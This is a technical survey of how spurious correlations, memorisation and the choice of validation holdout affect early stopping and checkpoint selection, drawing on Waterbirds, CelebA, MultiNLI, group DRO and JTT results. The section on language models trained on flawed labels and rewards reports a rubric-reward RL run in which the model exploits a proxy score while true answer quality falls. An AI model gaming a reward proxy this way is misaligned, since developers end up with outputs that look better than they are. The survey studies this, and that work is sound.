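Much the same condition appears in the theory of neural networks. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse a network with one hidden layer. Each input is the sum of a core feature vector $v_c$, a spurious feature vector $v_s$ and random noise. In its first steps such a network behaves almost like a linear model, which makes it possible to calculate what each feature contributes to the output. For a class with $n_c$ of the $n$ training examples, the contributions grow in proportion to

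$$\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \quad\text{(core)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n} \quad\text{(spurious)},$$

where $n_{c,s}$ counts the examples of the class that have the spurious feature and $n_{c',s}$ counts the examples of the other class that have it.

The Waterbirds training counts show how close the growth rates of the two features can be. The training set has 3,682 landbirds. A land background appears behind 3,498 of them and behind 56 waterbirds, a difference of 3,442. If Waterbirds fitted this model, the land background would grow faster than the landbird itself once its squared length was 7% greater than the landbird's. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of the same form for very wide networks: the spurious feature leads early in training when its strength, multiplied by $2\alpha-1$,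 exceeds the strength of the core feature, where $\alpha$ measures how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the label.

Early in training, the spurious feature pushes the network's predictions towards the correct label on majority examples and away from it on minority examples. Yang and colleagues prove that the network's outputs alone can soon separate nearly all majority examples from nearly all minority ones. This is why some methods use a network's early mistakes to guess group labels.

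A second result covers the point at which the network has learned everything a linear model can and begins to learn more complex functions. Let $R_s$ and $R_c$ be the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and core features. On majority examples, the core feature contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to an output whose target is $\pm 1$. If $R_s$ is a tenth of $R_c$, the core feature contributes at most about 0.14, even though it predicts the label better than the spurious feature does. The proof requires the minority groups to be a vanishing share of the data.

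Yang and colleagues checked the prediction on a five-class version of Colored MNIST in which 99.5% of the training images in each class share a colour. The output of LeNet-5, a small image network, depended almost entirely on colour up to the second epoch. The timing varies with the network's starting point. The groups in Waterbirds and CelebA became separable within one or two epochs in networks already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on part of ImageNet took longer, but by epoch 8 it clearly associated green leaves with insects, and it still did at the end of training.

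*Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues, 2024) shows how much earlier a network can learn a spurious feature than the intended one. In its Biased-MNIST experiment, the background colour matches the digit in 99% of training images. The network had fitted the colour after ten batches, a sixtieth of an epoch, but learned nothing usable about the digits' shapes until it had completed the first epoch. After ten epochs, its accuracy on data without the correlation was still 16.7%, where guessing gives 10%. In the paper's main comparison, a fully trained network reached 88.5%.

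A model can score about 99% on in-distribution data using colour alone, so almost all the in-distribution progress came in the first few batches. Almost all the progress in recognising digits came many epochs later.

By epoch ten, the network had learned more about digits from ordinary training than its predictions showed. When Nahon and colleagues removed the connections that carried colour information, without changing the remaining weights, accuracy rose to 46%, though it varied widely between runs. They chose which connections to remove using unbiased data with colour labels.

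### How the spurious feature delays the core feature

The spurious feature's head start matters because the network then learns the core feature more slowly than normal, as Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found in *Complexity Matters*. They built artificial data from strings of $+1$s and $-1$s, in which one part of the string determines the core feature and another part determines the spurious feature. The two features agree with probability $p$. The researchers could adjust the difficulty of each feature, which let them separate the effect of simplicity from the effect of correlation.

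Qiu and colleagues used two kinds of feature. A parity feature is the product of several entries, so changing any one entry flips its sign, and knowing most of the entries doesn't help predict it. A staircase feature comes from a sum such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, which a network can learn one term at a time. They consider the staircase closer to real data, where learning simple patterns helps a network learn complex ones.

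Their analysis explains the delay. Suppose one part of the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible, and so predicts the majority label with confidence $p$. Each majority example then has little error left to correct, and it pulls on the rest of the network with strength $1-p$. A minority example pulls with strength $p$, but such examples are rare. Adding the two gives $2p(1-p)$, where a network without a spurious feature would have $\tfrac12$. The gradient that drives core learning is therefore smaller by the factor

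$$4p(1-p),$$

which is 0.36 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.04 for $p = 0.99$.

In the experiments, the delay in learning the core feature was small until the correlation passed a threshold, then increased sharply. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, but even one almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning. When the network saw fresh examples at every step, it eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at $p = 0.99$. With a limited training set, slower learning also meant worse final performance.

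The order in which the network learned the spurious and core features depended on the type of feature. With parity features, the network's reliance on the spurious feature rose sharply before it had learned anything about the core feature. With staircase features, it learned both at once, in proportions that depended on their relative complexity and on $p$. A network may thus have no early stage in which it has learned only the spurious feature.

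Learning the core feature does not erase the spurious one either. Qiu and colleagues found that largely separate sets of neurons handled the two features. When $p$ was high, the spurious neurons kept their weights long after the network had learned the core feature. When $p$ was around 0.6, the spurious feature partly faded. For $p = 0.9$, the spurious output that minimises the loss function from their analysis is 2.20 before the network has learned the core feature, and about 1.10 once it predicts confidently from that feature. The spurious weight in the four-point dataset approaches the second value from below. In both models, the core part grows larger than the spurious part, which remains.

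A network does not always learn the core feature fully. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a network with one hidden layer from random initialization to the end of training. The label depends on whether two input entries differ, so neither entry is informative alone. A third entry, the shortcut, agrees with the label with probability $p$.

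Training goes through three stages:

- In a very short first stage, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the sign that makes the shortcut useful.
- The weights on the shortcut then grow exponentially, until the network's predictions follow the third entry almost everywhere. The core weights also grow, but from a much smaller base.
- In the last and longest stage, large margins on the majority slow the growth of the shortcut. They also remove most of the gradient that the core feature needs, so the core weights remain small.

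The main theorem concerns an extreme correlation, where the minority's share of the data shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. Accuracy then tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even though the same number of examples would be enough to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent.

With a fixed minority share, the weights on the shortcut stop growing once the network's confidence in it matches $p$. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, they then shrank, and at larger minority shares several neurons learned the core feature after about 500 steps. The network eventually classified both groups correctly, although it never completely dropped the shortcut. The paper supports this case with simulations and a simplified one-neuron model, not a full proof.

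The one-neuron model gives a formula for the time at which the core weight overtakes the spurious one:

$$\tau = \frac{\ln\!\left(\sqrt{\gamma}\,/\,w_0\right)}{2p(1-p)\,\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $w_0$ is the core weight at the start of the last stage. For $w_0 = 0.01$, the crossing comes at about 13 when $p = 0.9$ and at about 59 when $p = 0.99$. Reducing the minority from 10% to 1% of the data makes the wait more than four times as long.

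The training algorithm also affects how long a network relies on the shortcut. On Qiu and colleagues' artificial data, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. At similar training loss, the network trained with Adam had learned more about the core feature and retained less of the spurious one. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that, on Colored MNIST at a high learning rate, a neuron's use of the spurious feature built up and then dropped after a single large update, which the paper attributes to mistakes on minority examples. Two runs on the same data can therefore need different stopping times if they use different optimizers or learning rates.

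### Memorising the minority

In the cases described so far, longer training either helps or makes no difference. It can also do harm, because a large network can also fit minority examples by memorising them.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simple model of this, and Idrissi and colleagues plotted one version of it. Each input has a core feature, a spurious feature and 1,200 noise features. A classifier using only the core feature would misclassify about one example in 100 billion. The spurious feature has a correlation of only 0.8 with the label, but its scale is four times that of the core feature, so the classifier learns it faster.

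The noise features carry no information about the label, but when they outnumber the training examples, each example has a combination of noise values that identifies it. The model can put weight on that combination to correct its prediction for that example with little effect on the others.

Ordinary training found this solution. The model used the spurious feature for the majority and the fingerprints for the minority. In Idrissi and colleagues' plot, the model's predictions follow the spurious feature except in small islands around the minority training points, which it classifies correctly. A new minority example has a different fingerprint and falls outside the islands, so the model gets it wrong. This failure can't be detected from training accuracy on the minority, which is perfect.

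This is a form of the geometric skew, because fitting a few examples by their fingerprints takes less weight than making the core feature strong enough to fit all examples. Memorisation also stops minority examples from pushing the model towards the core feature, because their loss is close to zero once the model fits them by their fingerprints.

The effect of training time is clearest when training gives extra weight to minority groups. In the toy model, weighting the groups equally led the model to the core feature at first, but test accuracy on the worst group declined as training continued. In linear models, this is known to happen because logistic regression on separable data approaches the same max-margin classifier whatever positive weights the examples have, unless regularisation (any penalty or limit that keeps the model's weights small) is used. Reweighting therefore changes the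 classifiers the model passes through during training but not the one it approaches, and early stopping helps by ending training before worst-group accuracy declines. Discarding majority examples until the groups are equal in size does change the final classifier, and in the toy model it worked without careful stopping.

Idrissi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in large networks on the four standard datasets. With both reweighting and group DRO, worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined. On Waterbirds, the best reweighted model came from about epoch 3 of 360. Some models reached 100% training accuracy on the worst group but had much lower test accuracy on it, so they must have memorised some of those training examples.

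The study also tested restricting model selection to models trained without early stopping and with the lowest weight decay (a penalty on large weights) it tried. Averaged over the datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting, 10.3 for group DRO and 9.4 for ordinary training, but by only 1.5 for training on groups made equal in size by discarding data. Because the restriction applied to both weight decay and early stopping, the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from training too long.

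The evidence for a late decline in worst-group accuracy is weaker for ordinary training. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* finds that larger models have higher worst-group error when training upweights the minority, but that without upweighting, the error is high whatever the model's size. In ordinary training, worst-group accuracy may therefore have no early peak from which to decline.

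### What the two patterns predict about stopping

The delayed learning of core features is a reason to train longer, whereas the memorisation of minority examples is a reason to stop earlier. Delayed learning can occur without memorisation, as in Qiu and colleagues' main experiments and LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, which use fresh examples at every step. Memorisation requires a fixed training set and a model large enough to fit it completely. A large network that passes over a few thousand Waterbirds images hundreds of times can show both effects, with minority accuracy first rising and later falling.

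While the network is still learning the core feature, later checkpoints are better, but their in-distribution accuracy is only slightly higher. A model that uses only the spurious feature can gain at most $1-p$ in in-distribution accuracy, which is 5 points with the Waterbirds proportions and 1 point on Biased-MNIST. On a balanced holdout with two classes, it can gain up to 50 points. Balanced accuracy can be just as flat before the improvement starts, so the early-stopping patience has to be longer than this plateau, which lengthens as the correlation gets stronger.

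Once memorisation takes over, earlier checkpoints are better, but an in-distribution holdout tends to favour later ones. With a 95% majority, a point gained on the majority counts 19 times as much as a point lost on the minority, so a 1.1-point gain on the majority outweighs a 20-point fall on the minority. On a balanced holdout, the same change lowers the score by about 9.5 points, so selecting a checkpoint after training can recover the one with the peak score.

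## Stopping too early and stopping too late on in-distribution data

A developer who uses in-distribution validation data to decide when to stop can end training before the network has learned from the minority examples, or choose a checkpoint saved after it has started to memorise them. Researchers who tracked accuracy during training have found both errors, sometimes on the same dataset.

### Counterexamples that BERT learned late

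Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, a standard pretrained language model at the time, on two tasks. One was MultiNLI, with word overlap between the two sentences as the spurious attribute instead of negation. When every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the first usually entails the second. For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" entails "The doctor mentioned the manager", but "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail "The manager saw the tourists". HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates, measures how much a model relies on overlap. Models without pretraining score about 50% on it, no better than guessing.

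The other task was Quora Question Pairs (QQP), in which the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Questions made up of the same words usually mean the same thing, but PAWS, a test set of 677 question pairs, includes many with the same words but different meanings, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

On both tasks, in-distribution accuracy levelled off after about three epochs. Accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until about epoch 10, improving by more than 30% according to the paper. A developer watching only in-distribution accuracy would have seen no reason to train past the third or fourth epoch.

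Tu and colleagues traced the late gains to a small number of counterexamples in the training data. MultiNLI contains 727 pairs with complete overlap but no entailment (about 0.2% of the training set), and QQP contains 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings (0.07%). To test whether BERT was learning from such pairs, the researchers removed non-entailing pairs from MultiNLI, starting with those that had the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and with 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. In a similar test on QQP, with a model trained on several datasets at once, removing 228 counterexamples lowered PAWS accuracy by 7.7 points, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it by 1.6 points.

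The late learning was also visible in ordinary validation data when the researchers separated out the minority, the non-entailing MultiNLI pairs with at least 80% overlap. Training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Validation accuracy on them levelled off around epoch 10, while average validation accuracy stopped rising around epoch 5. The in-distribution holdout therefore contained evidence of the improvement, but it was not visible in the average. If pairs with complete overlap make up 0.2% of a holdout of 10,000, a model that goes from getting them all wrong to all right gains only about 20 correct answers.

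Tu and colleagues concluded that in-distribution validation performance is not enough to guide early stopping or model selection, and that robustness requires new selection criteria.

Tu and colleagues' own results suggest that the stopping rule matters as much as the data here. They trained every model for 20 epochs and kept the checkpoint that did best on the in-distribution validation set. BERT models chosen this way averaged 62.5% on HANS, whereas earlier work had reported 53.8% for the same model. Accuracy on MultiNLI was nearly the same, at 84.5% and 84.0%. Tu and colleagues attribute the gain to longer fine-tuning. When average accuracy is flat, small fluctuations decide which epoch scores best, so choosing from all 20 epochs had a fair chance of keeping a late checkpoint. A short patience rule would have ended the run soon after the plateau began. Stopping on validation loss could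 have been even worse, because the loss was already rising while average accuracy held steady.

Longer training helped much less on PAWS, where accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 33.5% in earlier work, probably because its pattern is harder to learn. Models trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but their accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%. HANS sentences follow a handful of templates and average 9 words, while PAWS sentences average 21 words and have more complex grammar. A few hundred counterexamples may be enough for a model to learn the HANS pattern but not the PAWS pattern, however long it trains.

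### Waterbirds and the price of unawareness

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw average accuracy on Waterbirds dip temporarily, and such a dip is even more likely than a plateau to make a patience rule stop a run too soon. In their later experiments, training ended when validation accuracy had not improved by more than 0.1 points in five epochs. If the minority makes up 5% of the validation data and majority accuracy stays the same, minority accuracy would have to rise by more than 2 points in those five epochs for training to continue.

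The same bias affects the choice of training settings, such as the learning rate. To measure its cost, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues define the price of unawareness. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of candidate settings for a training method, $W(\gamma)$ the worst-group test accuracy with setting $\gamma$, and $\gamma_{\text{avg}}$ the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. Then

$$\text{price} = \frac{\max_{\gamma \in \Gamma} W(\gamma)}{W(\gamma_{\text{avg}})}.$$

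The ratio of the best setting's worst-group accuracy to that of the setting selected by average accuracy is 1 when selecting by average accuracy loses no worst-group accuracy. A ratio of 1.5 means that the best setting's worst-group accuracy is one and a half times as high as the selected setting's.

They computed the price for ordinary training and for three methods that try to reduce reliance on spurious features without using group labels in training:

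- Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one, and gives more weight to examples on which the biased network has a high loss.
- Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first network for a few epochs, then trains a second from scratch on data in which the first network's mistakes appear many times.
- MaskTune takes an ordinary model, hides the parts of each image that the model relied on most, and continues training.

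The researchers reweighted the official Waterbirds holdout to match the group shares in the training set. For CelebA, they used 15% of the data. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of the selected setting with the mean over all settings tried, which is the accuracy a developer could expect from picking a setting at random.

| Dataset | Method | Selected by average accuracy | Mean over all settings | Price |
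|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary training | 44.9% | 27.2% | 1.03 |
| | LfF | 51.1% | 51.7% | 1.32 |
| | JTT | 44.5% | 49.6% | 1.36 |
| | MaskTune | 35.7% | 46.8% | 1.53 |
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 34.8% | 24.5% | 1.005 |
| | LfF | 40.0% | 45.6% | 1.68 |
| | JTT | 37.8% | 41.1% | 1.25 |
| | MaskTune | 37.0% | 29.9% | 1.07 |

For ordinary training, selecting by average accuracy worked almost as well as possible, and far better than picking at random. For JTT and MaskTune on Waterbirds, it did about 5 and 11 points worse than picking at random, respectively. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues explain that if some setting makes a method behave like ordinary training, that setting is likely to have the highest average accuracy on biased data, so the developer selects it and loses the benefit of the method.

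Part of the difficulty of using JTT is deciding when to stop training the first network, because the number of epochs is one of the method's settings. The candidates ranged from 1 to 50. The first network's mistakes are most useful for finding minority examples early in training, and the share of minority examples among those mistakes drops at a different rate on each dataset.

The ratio of the best setting's worst-group accuracy to the selected setting's can be large even when both accuracies are poor. On a coloured-digit task with a 99% correlation, the ratio for LfF was 5.3, but the selected setting had a worst-group accuracy of only 3%, so even the best setting reached only about 16%. The ratio also compares settings, not checkpoints. Early stopping on average validation accuracy chose the checkpoint in every run, including the run with the best setting, so the ratio of 1.03 for ordinary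 training doesn't show that its runs contained no better checkpoints.

### Group DRO and training to zero loss

Stopping too late is the main problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Sagawa and colleagues' version of group DRO, which focuses training on the worst group, requires a group label for every training example. It keeps a weight for each group and repeats three steps:

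1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss on the example, then rescale all weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Update the network on the example, with a step size proportional to the group's weight.

Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss, so they have more influence on the network's updates. This stops helping once the network fits the training data completely, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Both the ordinary objective and the group DRO objective are close to their minimum at that point, whether the network has learned to recognise birds or has memorised the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land.

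Ordinary models trained for a long time correctly classified at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, but only 41% to 66% of new examples from that group. According to the slides for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the ordinary model's test errors on Waterbirds were 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. Group DRO did better on Waterbirds but hardly differed from ordinary training on the other two datasets.

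Sagawa and colleagues then repeated the training, cutting the number of epochs from 300 to 1 on Waterbirds, from 50 to 1 on CelebA, and from 20 to 3 on MultiNLI. Average accuracy in the table weights each group by its share of the training data, so it approximates accuracy on an in-distribution holdout.

| Training | Dataset | Long run: average | Long run: worst group | Short run: average | Short run: worst group |
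|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary | CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Ordinary | MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | Waterbirds | 97.4% | 76.9% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Group DRO | CelebA | 94.7% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Group DRO | MultiNLI | 82.0% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With group DRO, a developer choosing between the two runs by average accuracy would take the long one on all three datasets. That choice would gain 0.6 to 4.2 points of average accuracy but lose 9 points on the worst group in Waterbirds, 47 in CelebA and 11 in MultiNLI. With ordinary training, the same rule leads to the better choice on Waterbirds and CelebA, where one epoch is much too short. On MultiNLI, the choice makes almost no difference.

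These comparisons cover only two endpoints, so they don't show when worst-group accuracy peaked during training. The paper's final benchmark comes closer to showing this, because it kept the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy and also searched over penalties on large weights. Ordinary training then reached worst-group accuracies of 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI, only 1 to 7 points better than the long runs. The equivalent search for group DRO reached 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7%, although it also included an adjustment that emphasizes small groups. A better stopping time therefore helped group DRO far more than ordinary training.

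Like early stopping, a strong penalty on large weights can prevent a network from fitting every example. Raising the penalty to 10,000 times its default value increased group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%. A penalty of 1,000 times the default also helped in the CelebA comparison described earlier, but stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI. The paper reports an overall improvement of 10 to 40 points from combining group DRO with stronger regularisation. Ordinary training became worse under the same penalties, with a worst-group accuracy of 21.3% on Waterbirds. When a network can't fit everything, ordinary training fits the small groups poorly because they contribute little to the average loss.

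### Class-balanced training over long runs

A network can memorise minority examples even when the developer has no group labels and balances only the classes. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* compares three ways to balance classes. Upsampling draws examples from the smaller class more often, upweighting multiplies their loss, and subsetting discards examples from the larger class until the classes are the same size. The researchers trained without early stopping until the networks had almost completely fitted the data, which took about three times as many steps as usual on CelebA.

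When classes were balanced by upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training and ended no better than without class balancing. The paper attributes the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class. In CelebA, non-blond people outnumber blond people by 5.7 to 1, so upsampling draws each photograph of a blond person 5.7 times as often as each one of a non-blond person. The network therefore sees the same 1,387 photographs of blond men far more often than it would in ordinary training. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse. Idrissi and colleagues' training curves also peaked early under reweighting, but they had tuned their stopping times with group labels, which may explain why they didn't see such a collapse on real datasets.

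Subsetting avoids repeating examples, and it worked best on CelebA. On Waterbirds it lowered worst-group accuracy because one minority group, landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class. Making the classes equal in size removes more than two thirds of the landbirds and leaves only about 56 of the 184 on water. Whether a developer needs to stop early therefore depends on how the training data are balanced and which class the rare examples belong to.

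### Language models trained on flawed labels and rewards

In the image experiments, the labels are mostly right and the misleading signal is in the input. A holdout can also mislead because its labels have the same systematic errors as the training labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this with language models from the GPT-4 family. The researchers trained a small model, the supervisor, to label examples, then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They wanted the student to do the task well, not to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

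$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor accuracy}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 80%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap.

When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the first epoch. The student was learning to reproduce the supervisor's errors. It could not have been memorising repeated examples, because it had seen each one at most once. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training.

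On a set of standard language tasks, stopping at the best point according to the correct labels gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping according to the supervisor's labels. Stopping based on held-out data labelled by the supervisor therefore captured only about a third of the available gain. In the example above, 10 points of PGR would equal 2 points of accuracy. For reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, stopping on correct labels improved PGR by about 5 points over training to the end.

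The researchers call stopping on correct labels "cheating", because a developer with only weak supervision would not have those labels. They also used test data to find the best stopping point, which slightly exaggerates the gain. When the student and supervisor differed greatly in size, adding a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions cut the advantage of correct labels over the supervisor's labels from about 15 points to about 5.

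Later work found the same overfitting in other models. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports it for three families of language models on mathematics benchmarks. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a simplified setting with abundant data, that a student can generalise better than its supervisor if training stops early, but gives no guarantee for a student trained to convergence.

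Reinforcement learning can produce a similar divergence without a fixed set of wrong labels. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. It compared a proxy score that training can exploit with a gold score meant to measure real quality. On medical questions from outside the training distribution, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined, leaving the model worse at step 600 than at step 240, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The experiment did not compare holdouts, but choosing a checkpoint by the proxy score would have meant stopping far too late.

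### Fine-tuning without a planted bias

Fine-tuned language models can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data when nobody has built a spurious correlation into the task. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems and compared the checkpoints from epochs 3 and 10. On two benchmarks similar to the training data, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.4% (GSM8K) and fell from 28.9% to 28.5% (MATH). Across six benchmarks from other sources, average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.1%.

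The later checkpoint was also less robust to harmless changes in wording. When the researchers added a neutral opening phrase to the GSM8K questions, it averaged 72.4%, compared with 74.1% for the earlier one. The later checkpoint's perplexity on GSM8K, which measures how unlikely the reference solutions are under the model, was about four and a half times as high. Ruan and colleagues found that choosing by validation accuracy tended to keep later checkpoints, while choosing by perplexity tended to keep earlier ones. An in-distribution holdout could support either choice, depending on which metric is used.

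Perplexity is not a safe default, though. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) compared the final checkpoint with the one that had the lowest validation loss, and therefore the lowest perplexity, in 75 completed fine-tuning runs of models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The lowest-loss checkpoint was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the final one (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32). Because all the other checkpoints came before the final one, selecting by loss kept a checkpoint from too early in these runs.

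Selecting checkpoints by the accuracy of the model's generated answers avoided that loss but showed no clear gain over keeping the final checkpoint. In 60 mathematics runs, the difference was 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Apparent improvements were often noise. Chang and colleagues picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the evaluation questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

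These effects are small compared with the differences of 9 to 47 points in the group DRO experiments. The fine-tuning runs were short (at most 756 steps), and the test questions resembled the validation questions. These results give a rough idea of how much checkpoint choice matters when the validation set is representative of the data the model will be used on.

### Conditions that lead to each error

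Low accuracy on a minority group can mean that training stopped too early or too late, and the group's training accuracy helps show which. After one epoch of ordinary training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' model was right on 7.1% of the worst group's training examples and 6.7% of its test examples, so it had not yet learned from the group. After 300 epochs of group DRO, the model was right on 100% of the worst group's training examples and 76.9% of its test examples, and less training gave a better result. This check requires group labels only for the training data.

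Stopping too early is most likely when counterexamples are rare but follow a pattern that the network can learn, and training gives them no extra weight. Early stopping with short patience is especially risky in this case. Training longer helps with HANS-like examples, but much less with patterns as difficult as those in PAWS.

Stopping too late is most likely when training gives extra weight to the minority, directly through group DRO or indirectly through class balancing, and continues until the network fits every example. The best checkpoint can then occur in the first few epochs. Systematic errors in the training labels or rewards also make late stopping more likely, particularly when the holdout score contains the same errors. Long runs of ordinary training are less risky on the standard image datasets, where worst-group accuracy is low throughout and the best epoch is only slightly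 better than the last.

The number of epochs is a poor guide in either case. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) tried to predict lasting declines in out-of-distribution accuracy before they occurred, using only measurements on data from the training source. In a controlled task with a spurious feature, training time alone had no predictive value. But Monin found a clear warning signal by fitting a simple logistic regression to how the measurements changed over time, and these changes were much more informative than the current values. Changes in the model's confidence and in the entropy (spread) of its predictions remained informative when Monin applied the predictor to a different type of network without retraining it.

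## How much accuracy the choice of holdout costs

Researchers can measure how much a poor selection score lowers accuracy by training one set of models, choosing among them with two different scores, and comparing the chosen models on the same test data. Most of the figures come from two 2021 papers. Both compare selection by average accuracy on the holdout with selection by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels.

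### Just Train Twice, selected in two ways

Liu and colleagues made the comparison for JTT, their own method, which works in two stages:

1. Train an ordinary model for $T$ epochs and collect the training examples it gets wrong. These form the error set.
2. Train a second model on data in which each example from the error set appears $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example appears once.

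JTT's first stage has to stop early, because a network that fits all its training data leaves the error set empty. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the error set, which contained 87.5% of them. JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used group labels in the holdout to choose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the final checkpoint.

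They then repeated the selection using average accuracy instead, for JTT and two other methods that train without group labels, LfF and CVaR DRO. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over a fixed fraction of the training examples, those with the highest loss at the time. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, selected by average | Waterbirds, selected by worst group | CelebA, selected by average | CelebA, selected by worst group |
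|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Selecting models by average rather than worst-group accuracy lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy by 24 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, and that of the other two methods by 14 to 53 points. All three then did worse than the paper's ordinary model, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. That comparison favours the ordinary model, though, because Liu and colleagues had selected it by worst-group accuracy.

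*Just Train Twice* reports that tuning its method, JTT, for average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties on large weights and more epochs of training. Both changes make it easier for a network to memorise the examples that JTT repeats, after which repeating them has little effect. Tuning for average accuracy can also select $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 1$, which makes JTT the same as ordinary training. On Waterbirds, the ordinary model had an average accuracy of 97.3%, compared with 93.3% for the best JTT model.

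### Seven methods on four datasets

Idrissi and colleagues ran a larger comparison of ordinary training, JTT, group DRO and four ways of balancing the training data. These four balance either the classes or the groups, by either subsampling (discarding examples from the larger ones) or reweighting (drawing examples from the smaller ones more often). For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and trained five models with each combination. Runs lasted 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the two text datasets.

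They first selected the settings and the epoch together by worst-group validation accuracy. They then measured how much worst-group test accuracy fell when they selected by average accuracy instead and, separately, when they considered only models trained without early stopping and with the lowest weight decay. The figures are averages over the four datasets.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Points lost, selected by average | Points lost, no early stopping and weak decay |
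|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 15.6 | 9.4 |
| JTT | 74.1% | 19.7 | 9.9 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 13.1 | 6.5 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 24.4 | 8.5 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 17.2 | 12.0 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 14.9 | 10.3 |

Replacing ordinary training with the best method raised worst-group accuracy by 7 points, while selecting models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered it by at least 10. Group subsampling did best under average selection, but its 68.4% was below the 73.5% that ordinary training reached when models were selected by worst-group accuracy. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for model selection and less for training. On this evidence, a developer who can label only the training set or the holdout should label the holdout.

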